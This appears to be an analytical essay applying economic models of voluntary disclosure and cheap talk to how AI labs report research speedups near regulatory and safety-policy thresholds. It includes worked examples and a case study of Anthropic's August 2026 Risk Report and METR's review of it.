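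Google reacted by trying harder. Cai reports that in April Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, as Anthropic pulled ahead with a preview of Claude Mythos. Brin also pushed Google to put resources into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human intervention. This doesn't fit the idea that a visible lead discourages rivals, although a company with less money than Google might have reacted differently.

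On 30 November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that Google DeepMind was attributing Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement. Competitors' claims may have prompted this, but Google also had investors to reassure. Its shares had fallen 4% in August on the day it announced new leadership for Google DeepMind.

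## When a regulator acts only above a threshold

Google could respond to Anthropic's lead by trying a little or a lot harder. A regulator often has fewer options, because a law either applies to a company or it doesn't. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models such an opponent, which does nothing until its estimate of a company reaches a threshold, then takes an action that costs the company a fixed amount.

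Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model in four steps:

1. A company learns its own value. Outsiders know only the range of possible values and how likely each one is.
2. The company publishes its value truthfully or stays silent.
3. Investors and the opponent see the same thing and form the same estimate. Investors set the company's price equal to it.
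4. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the opponent acts and the company bears the cost.

The company wants the highest price after subtracting that cost. When publishing itself is free and companies don't choose at random, the equilibria are as follows:

- Full disclosure is always an equilibrium.
- Total silence is never an equilibrium.
- Partial disclosure is sometimes an equilibrium, "albeit not frequently". Companies from two separate ranges then stay silent. One range runs from the lowest value to a point below the threshold. The other starts at the threshold and runs to a higher point, which may be the top of the scale. Everyone else publishes.

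Companies will not all stay silent, whatever outsiders think a silent company is worth. If outsiders' estimate is below the regulator's threshold, a company whose value lies between the two can publish and get a better price without prompting the regulator to act. If the estimate is at or above the threshold, the regulator acts against silent companies anyway, so the best companies publish to get a better price.

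### Working out who stays silent

In an invented example, a company's acceleration factor *s* is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. Investors value the company at the *s* they expect, and a regulator imposes a cost of 0.75 if it expects *s* to be 2 or more.

Let *P* be the price of a silent company, and suppose it is below 2, so the regulator does not act against silent companies. A company with *s* below 2 gets *s* by publishing and *P* by staying silent, so it publishes if *s* is above *P*. A company with *s* of 2 or more gets *s* − 0.75 by publishing, so it publishes if *s* is above *P* + 0.75. The silent companies are therefore those from 1 to *P* and those from 2 to *P* + 0.75.

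In equilibrium, *P* must equal the average *s* of the silent companies. The lower silent range is *P* − 1 wide, with its midpoint at (*P* + 1)/2. The upper one is *P* − 1.25 wide, with its midpoint at (*P* + 2.75)/2. Weighting each midpoint by the width of its range gives

*P* = [(*P* − 1)(*P* + 1)/2 + (*P* − 1.25)(*P* + 2.75)/2] / (2*P* − 2.25)

This simplifies to *P*² − 3*P* + 2.21875 = 0, which has two solutions, about 1.68 and 1.32. Both are equilibria. The table shows which companies do what, with the share of all companies in brackets.

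| Companies | Silence priced at 1.68 | Silence priced at 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, silent | 1 to 1.68 (34%) | 1 to 1.32 (16%) |
| Below the line, publish | 1.68 to 2 (16%) | 1.32 to 2 (34%) |
| Just over the line, silent | 2 to 2.43 (21%) | 2 to 2.07 (4%) |
| Well over the line, publish | 2.43 to 3 (29%) | 2.07 to 3 (46%) |

If investors value a silent company at 1.68, a company with a factor of 2.2 stays silent because it would get only 1.45 by publishing. A company at 2.8 publishes because it still gets 2.05 after the regulator acts. Companies therefore withhold figures just over the threshold of 2 but publish very high ones. Seeing several published figures just under 2 and none just over it isn't enough to conclude that progress tends to stop at 2.

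The slow companies can stay silent only because some faster ones do too, which keeps up the price investors will pay for a silent company. If the faster ones disclosed, the usual unraveling would force every company except the slowest to disclose as well.

In the third equilibrium, every company discloses its factor. If outsiders assume that a silent company has the lowest possible factor, a company gets 1 by staying silent. Every company below the threshold gets at least 1 by publishing, and a company just above it gets 1.25, so none of them gains by staying silent.

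Investors pay a fair price on average, so these equilibria differ only in how often the regulator acts. The average company gets 1.79 when investors price a silent company at 1.68, 1.65 when they price it at 1.32, and 1.63 under full disclosure. The test that Gertner and colleagues proposed for the entry game would select the first equilibrium, which has the most silence.

### How the cost changes the gap

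Partial disclosure exists in this example only if the cost the regulator imposes is between about 0.71 and 1. Below 0.71, too few companies over the threshold want to hide, so outsiders value silent companies less and everyone publishes. As the cost rises, the range of companies that stay silent can widen quickly. At 0.9, outsiders can value a silent company at 1.89, and companies from 2 to 2.79 stay silent. Once the cost reaches 1, every company over the threshold would want to hide. Outsiders would then value a silent company at 2, and the regulator would act on silence. Hiding would be pointless, so every company publishes. A regulator that made its rule harsher could therefore see fewer companies publish at first and then, past some point, all of them.

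Suijs adds a direct cost of publishing, such as the fee for an audit that makes the figure believable. Even a small fee rules out full disclosure, because some company would always gain less than the fee by publishing. It also becomes possible that no company publishes. Suppose the regulator's threshold is 2.1, an audit costs 0.25 and the regulator's action still costs the company 0.75. If nobody publishes, investors pay 2 and the regulator doesn't act. A company just below 2.1 would get about 1.85 by publishing, and even the fastest company would get only 3 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 2, so no company gains by publishing.

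If the regulator's action costs companies enough, slow ones may pay for an audit just to prove that they are slow. Suppose the threshold is back at 2, the audit fee is 0.1 and the regulatory cost is 1.25. In one equilibrium, only companies with factors between 2 and 2.2 stay silent. The regulator acts against them whether or not they disclose, so they stay silent to save the fee. A company with a factor of 1 pays for the audit and gets 0.9, slightly more than the 0.85 it would get if it stayed silent and outsiders took it for one of those companies. By the same logic, a laboratory might pay an outside evaluator to confirm an unimpressive result.

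### Testing the model in experimental markets

In 1995, Ronald King and David Wallin reported a test of Wagenhofer's model in experimental markets. They added an opponent to their earlier design, in which a manager held an asset, sometimes learned its value privately and chose whether to disclose it before investors bid. According to Ackert and colleagues, the results fitted partial disclosure better than full disclosure and agreed with Wagenhofer's predictions.

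This evidence is useful because full disclosure is always one of the possible equilibria, and theory alone can't determine which one people will reach. King and Wallin's earlier markets had supported full disclosure when investors knew the manager was informed, so adding an opponent seems to have been enough to make managers hold information back.

King and Wallin fixed the opponent's behavior in advance. This is a reasonable way to model a law that applies automatically once a company crosses a threshold, but a poor way to model officials who can investigate, negotiate or change the rule.

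### What real regulators can do

In Wagenhofer's model, the opponent knows only what the public knows, but a government can ask companies for more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposes that companies file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and report material changes within four business days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the plan would give Washington a closer view of AI's role in building new models. If the regulator already had the number, a company above the threshold would bear the 0.75 cost whether or not it published. Publishing would then add no cost, so unraveling among investors could start again.

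Regulators can also treat silence as a warning. When the average estimate of a silent company's speedup is 1.68, there is a 39% chance that the company is above the threshold, but the model's regulator does nothing because the average is below 2. If the regulator instead investigated any silent company with at least a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold, the equilibrium at 1.68 would collapse, since silence would no longer prevent an investigation. The equilibrium at 1.32 would survive because the chance there is 18%.

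A regulator could also respond to silence with a new rule for the whole industry. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) finds that companies disclose more when threatened with stricter disclosure rules, but mostly just enough to prevent them. In many cases this works only if some companies disclose more than others, so each has a reason to leave the extra disclosure to someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed measures of AI's role in their research, and a laboratory that discloses less might benefit if those measures satisfied legislators.

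Regulation may also help a company, particularly if it restrains competitors. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with rules inside the United States could also be worthwhile. Even a benefit too small to outweigh the harm of regulation to a company can change what companies publish. In the worked example, if limits on rivals were worth even 0.05 to a company, the net cost would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, and partial disclosure would no longer be an equilibrium.

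Companies can also try to influence the threshold, which Wagenhofer takes as given. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already under discussion. A company that expects to influence the threshold has another reason to consider which of its figures legislators see first.

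### Which triggers a speedup figure could set off

A trigger is a level of capability or acceleration at which a law, regulator or company policy requires action. Most existing laws use other measures, such as training compute. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* gives the main computing thresholds as 10²⁶ training operations for California's SB 53 and 10²⁵ for the European Union's AI Act. Developers can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed it.

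AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. LawAI likewise groups New York's RAISE Act with California's SB 53. A company does not take on any of these duties by saying that its research has become faster. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists a response to recursive self-improvement among the work that California still has to do.

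Congress has more ambitious proposals, though none is law. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating acceleration itself. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a narrower bill on monitoring self-improvement.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What sets it off | Could a published speedup figure do so? |
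|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In use | Mainly training compute | No, but officials might ask questions |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Training compute, then incidents | Only through a company's own policy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar to SB 53 | Not by itself |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Breach of government standards, or serious danger | Yes, as evidence that a company had exceeded a limit on growth |
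| MONITOR Act | Proposed in the Senate | Release of an advanced model | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Evaluations and dangerous models | Unlikely by itself |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Proposed | Federal monitoring and requests for data | It could prompt a request |
| Company safety policies | In use | Capability or acceleration levels | Yes, if the figure uses the policy's measure |

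Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A published acceleration factor could be evidence that a company had broken a growth limit, but CAISI would first have to set that limit and decide how to measure it. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

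The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start much sooner. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A high speedup figure would hardly prove such a danger, though it might add to officials' concern about a model they were already investigating.

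The July version of the FRONTIER Act raised a similar possibility. It allowed emergency orders over imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on that version, companies had 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which the bill defined by four triggers, three of which required no harm. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

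Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company would need a licence regardless of its research pace, though that pace might affect how closely officials examined the application. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, regardless of how much AI has sped up their research.

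The Whitesides bill would let federal evaluators ask developers for their internal measures of AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review. An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government use test results, including those on automated AI development, to plan permanent oversight (congress.wiki). Neither bill makes a particular speedup figure a trigger for regulatory action. Three other Senate proposals, from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had no timetable for a vote as of September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

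Company policies fit Wagenhofer's threshold best, because some name a rate of progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a "critical" level for AI self-improvement. One way to reach it was for AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had a level for AI that substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and Anthropic has used a doubling of the rate of progress.

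A company applying its own policy already knows its internal figures, so it is still obliged to act if it doesn't publish them. But withholding them makes it harder for outsiders to tell that the company has reached the threshold. If OpenAI published a sustained factor of 6 on the measure in its 2025 framework, readers could compare that number with the policy. They couldn't do the same with a code share of 95%, because the framework set no threshold for code share.

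California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties if they don't follow it. If a company publishes a speedup figure above the threshold in its own framework but hasn't taken the steps the framework requires, that figure could be used as evidence against it. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a higher threshold or vaguer wording when it writes the framework. If Wagenhofer's model applies, companies are most likely to withhold figures just above the threshold they chose.

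## A company report near a threshold: Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic spent much of 2026 close to a threshold of this kind. Its safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a reason for stronger safeguards. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less sure in a private version of the report. METR read both versions and spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, so outsiders know more about this case than about any other speedup claim near a threshold.

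### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the version in force since 8 July, the company can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

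1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity.
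3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

METR refers to an "early warning threshold", a phrase that doesn't appear in the policy. METR most likely means this test, the only one in the policy that involves a factor of 2.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would have produced in two. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows 3 times in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, which a company at the doubled rate achieves in one year. If its compute still grows only 3 times that year, its algorithms must become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient, which would have taken three years at the old rate.

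Anthropic has reworded the test repeatedly. In February 2026 it described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

The July revision dealt with a different case, in which progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate and AI brings it back to that rate. AI has then doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might simply continue at its old rate. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize." Both revisions made the test harder to meet than it was on its loosest reading. METR later judged models dated 15 July, a week after the July revision took effect.

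### What crossing it requires

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically require Anthropic to pause. The policy lists what the company plans to do at that point:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems
- test systematically whether Claude has dangerous tendencies
- get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
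- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside party

Some of this work began well before August, as Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says those are public goals, not hard commitments.

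Two other consequences could be more burdensome. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic redacts the public Risk Report so heavily that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. It could withhold from that version only what the law or its own legal rights required, not information that was merely sensitive.

Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. It would also wait if every competitor that would soon have a similar model had strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fell short. OpenAI also reports fast progress, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it was far ahead.

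Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### February's survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Much of its evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

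In its original May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

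METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It also recommended that Anthropic publish measures that could show acceleration earlier.

### August's two versions

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's clearest tests had by then saturated, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer show further improvement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating.

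Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the report, says the rating is unchanged but held with less conviction. But METR's May review gives the February conclusion as "very low", so the rating may have risen a step.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

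The public statement could have been correct. If Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, "not yet" was its best guess. But readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, or know that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be over 2.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold at the time. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, and progress can be fast before any model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

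### Eleven weeks of access

METR published its own assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

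Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and included models Anthropic had never released.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's scores compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
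| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. METR said most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

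METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrects them. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make comparisons with their scores less reliable. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

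The unreleased models strengthened the case that the pace of progress had changed lastingly. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Including the recent internal models makes that reading harder to defend, and it raised the estimated speedup from a factor of about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Rivals and regulators who track only released models would therefore have underestimated the speedup.

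METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easier to grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) simplified the conclusion to twice as fast as a year ago.

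### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

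The 80% matters because "twice as fast" can be measured against the old rate or against what today's rate would be without AI. Suppose progress used to run at 1 and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased Anthropic's August statement as a comparison with working without AI. On that reading, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been true in October even if the rate of progress had doubled.

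Read strictly, the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, and METR's central figures would fall short. But under the policy, AI need only *plausibly* explain a *substantial* part of the doubling, which suggests that Anthropic didn't intend such a demanding test. METR's baseline period also runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping with some research, while the policy uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

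In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

Cotra also explains why staff might report a much higher uplift than 2. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speedup.

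Cotra assumes that researchers' labour matters about as much as the computing power for their experiments, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times the labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra puts the uplift now needed at roughly 10 times.

Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and other reasonable assumptions would give a different uplift.

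### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

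According to Cotra, the missing evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI. According to Mowshowitz, it also includes METR's analysis of what might slow further progress. These omissions bear directly on the second and third conditions of Anthropic's test. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence that progress has doubled, but very little of the evidence on whether AI caused the doubling or whether progress will accelerate further.

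Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

### Secrecy, the trigger or uncertainty

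Secrecy is a good explanation for the November redactions, because rivals would most like to learn the methods. METR controlled its own conclusions, and Anthropic let it publish the main one.

Avoiding a trigger explains the public wording in August better than secrecy does, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from "about 2" that it couldn't learn from "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic said publicly that it was below the threshold while admitting privately that it might be above it. This resembles Wagenhofer's model, in which companies just over a threshold hide among those below it.

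But Anthropic had limited reason to avoid this trigger. Some of the required work had already begun, and the promises to delay development depend on circumstances that may not apply. The main immediate consequence would have been outside review of a nearly complete report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded a review and hadn't. Yet METR started work two days before the report came out, and Anthropic gave it the private version. At least 200 employees must also receive a complete copy of each Risk Report, so the private wording was never limited to a small group.

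A company can also want to avoid an awkward headline even if it isn't worried about what its own policy would require. Officials, journalists and staff would probably react more strongly to "we may have crossed our threshold" than to "not yet", whatever the policy required next.

Honest uncertainty explains why Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2 and why it hesitated to say it had crossed the threshold. METR's results show how hard the call was. If we treat METR's confidence interval as a rough guide to the likely values, there is about a 40% chance that the benchmark factor is above 2, even before allowing for other choices of analysis. But uncertainty doesn't explain why Anthropic told its private readers about the doubt and left it out of the public sentence. Anthropic could have written "probably just under 2, and possibly over" without revealing anything about its methods.

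So secrecy probably accounts for most of the redactions, and uncertainty for the estimate itself. Neither explains the missing caveat in August. Fear of the reaction might, but so might careless summarizing, and the public evidence can't settle which it was. More evidence could help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What further evidence would show |
|---|---|
| Protecting secrets | Anthropic removed details useful to rivals, whether they suggested a factor above or below 2 |
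| Avoiding a trigger | The removed evidence mostly suggested a crossing, or drafts of the August report lost their caveats because of the threshold |
| Honest uncertainty | Staff disagreed at the time, and Anthropic reports a crossing once its estimates are clearly above 2 |
| Careless summarizing | Public summaries also leave out doubts on subjects where no threshold is near |

METR saw the unredacted evidence and could say which conclusion most of it supported without revealing the details. Drafts of the August report would be better evidence of motive, but only Anthropic has them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows.

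The next Risk Report should also help show whether Anthropic is avoiding the threshold. The company has promised a report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If its estimates are clearly above 2 by then, it will have to report that it has crossed the threshold, explain why the other conditions aren't met, or change the test again. Another change that kept it below the threshold would make it more likely that the company is avoiding it, even if the new wording was reasonable in itself.

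Anthropic let METR publish its headline, which is evidence against a determined effort to hide that the company had crossed the threshold. This evidence is weaker than it would have been in August because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic had already told investors in a prospectus filed earlier the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

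## When opposed audiences make a claim believable

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, but most speedup claims get no such check. The disclosure models so far assume that a company can stay silent but cannot lie. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is free to make and nobody can check it. Listeners should believe it only if the speaker has a reason to be truthful. A company seeking money from investors has a reason to exaggerate, but a second audience can give it a reason to be accurate.

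Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, model this situation. With investors and regulators as the audiences, it works as follows:

1. A company learns whether its research is fast or slow. The audiences know only how likely each is.
2. The company says "fast" or "slow", truthfully or not.
3. Each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to a fast company and one to a slow company. It cares only about choosing the right one.
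4. The company's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

A claim is credible if neither type of company would gain by making the other type's claim.

### How two temptations can cancel out

In an invented example, a company gets 0 from any audience that thinks it is slow. The table shows what it gets from an audience that thinks it is fast.

| Who thinks the company is fast | Effect on a fast company | Effect on a slow company |
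|---|---|---|
| Investors | +5 | +3 |
| Regulators | −3 | −4 |
| Both | +2 | −1 |

Investors and regulators are opposed audiences because their reactions push the company in opposite directions. A company speaking only to investors would say "fast" whether or not it was, and one speaking only to regulators would always say "slow", so neither audience would learn anything. In public, a fast company gains 2 by saying "fast", while a slow one would lose 1. Only the fast company makes the claim, so both audiences can believe it.

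When investors reward both types equally, the claim is credible only if the reward is between 3 and 4. If the reward is 10, saying "fast" in public brings the fast company 7 and the slow one 6, so both say it and nobody should believe them. If the reward is 2, neither type wants to say it.

Farrell and Gibbons call the original example mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience keeps the company honest with the other. Their model has five cases. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the effect on a fast company of being thought fast, and the second is the effect of the same belief on a slow one. A claim to be fast is credible when the first number is positive and the second is negative.

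| Case | Investors alone | Regulators alone | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +5, −2 | +1, −4 | +6, −6 |
| One-sided discipline | +5, −2 | −3, −4 | +2, −6 |
| Subversion | +2, −2 | −3, −4 | −1, −6 |
| Mutual discipline | +5, +3 | −3, −4 | +2, −1 |
| No communication | +10, +10 | −3, −4 | +7, +6 |

In the first three rows, a slow company doesn't want to fool investors, perhaps because it will soon need more money from them and they will have seen its results by then. Investors could therefore believe what the company told them in private. Under one-sided discipline, the company is also honest in public, so regulators hear the truth too. Under subversion, even a fast company won't say "fast" in public because it worries about how regulators would react, so investors lose information they could have had in private.

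Farrell and Gibbons prove that if a company would be honest with each audience separately, it would also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, adds a third type of company and finds cases where companies can credibly convey some information in private but none in public.

### When a company would rather be vague

Even if a truthful claim would be credible, audiences may ignore what the company says and act on what they already believed. In the mutual discipline example, honest public talk gives a fast company 2 and a slow one 0. What the two types get from uninformative talk depends on how each audience acts without better information:

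| Investors treat the company as | Regulators treat it as | Fast company gets | Slow company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2 | −1 |
| Slow | Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Slow | Fast | −3 | −4 |
| Fast | Slow | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, both types prefer to be vague. This could happen if investors buy when they see at least a 40% chance that a company is fast, while regulators wait until the chance is 60%. If a vague statement leaves both audiences at 50%, the company gets the investment without the regulation. A clear statement would either bring regulation or lose the investment.

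If both audiences would otherwise treat a fast company as slow, it can point out that it gains 2 if they believe a true claim to be fast, but would lose 1 if they believed a false one. Farrell and Gibbons think this argument should work, because the audiences can't dispute the company's incentives.

### Ranges instead of exact figures

A real speedup could take many values, so a second audience can affect how precisely a company reports it. In *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, Newman and Sansing (1993) study an established company, a shareholder and a possible competitor. As Rahman (2012) explains in *A Review of Firms’ Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, the shareholder wants to know the company's true value to decide how much to spend now and how much later. The manager acts in the shareholder's interest and, without the competitor, would report that value.

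The competitor gives the manager a reason to understate the figure. If entering the market costs so little that the competitor will come in regardless, or so much that it never will, lying won't change its decision and the manager can still be precise. If the cost is between these extremes and entry would do serious damage, the manager reports a range, because an exact figure would be less credible when everyone knows the company wants to discourage entry. As the damage from entry falls, the reports that deter entry become more precise.

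*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) gives shareholders different aims from those in Newman and Sansing's model. They plan to sell some of their shares, so they want investors to overestimate the company, but they also want an existing competitor to underestimate demand and produce less. Neither audience has reason to believe what the company tells it privately, but public reports can be credible as long as they give ranges. The second audience therefore makes an otherwise worthless report informative, whereas in Newman and Sansing's model it makes an honest report less precise.

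Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, sets out the formulas, which allow a worked example. Suppose the price is *t* minus the two companies' total output, production is free, and *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 120. Only one company knows *t*, and it must raise 290 by selling shares. It reports either "below 90" or "above 90", which leads to these results:

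| Report | Competitor's output | Share of company sold | Owners' payoff if *t* is 70 | Owners' payoff if *t* is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Below 90" | 25 | 45% | 278 | 993 |
| "Above 90" | 35 | 23% | 235 | 1,078 |

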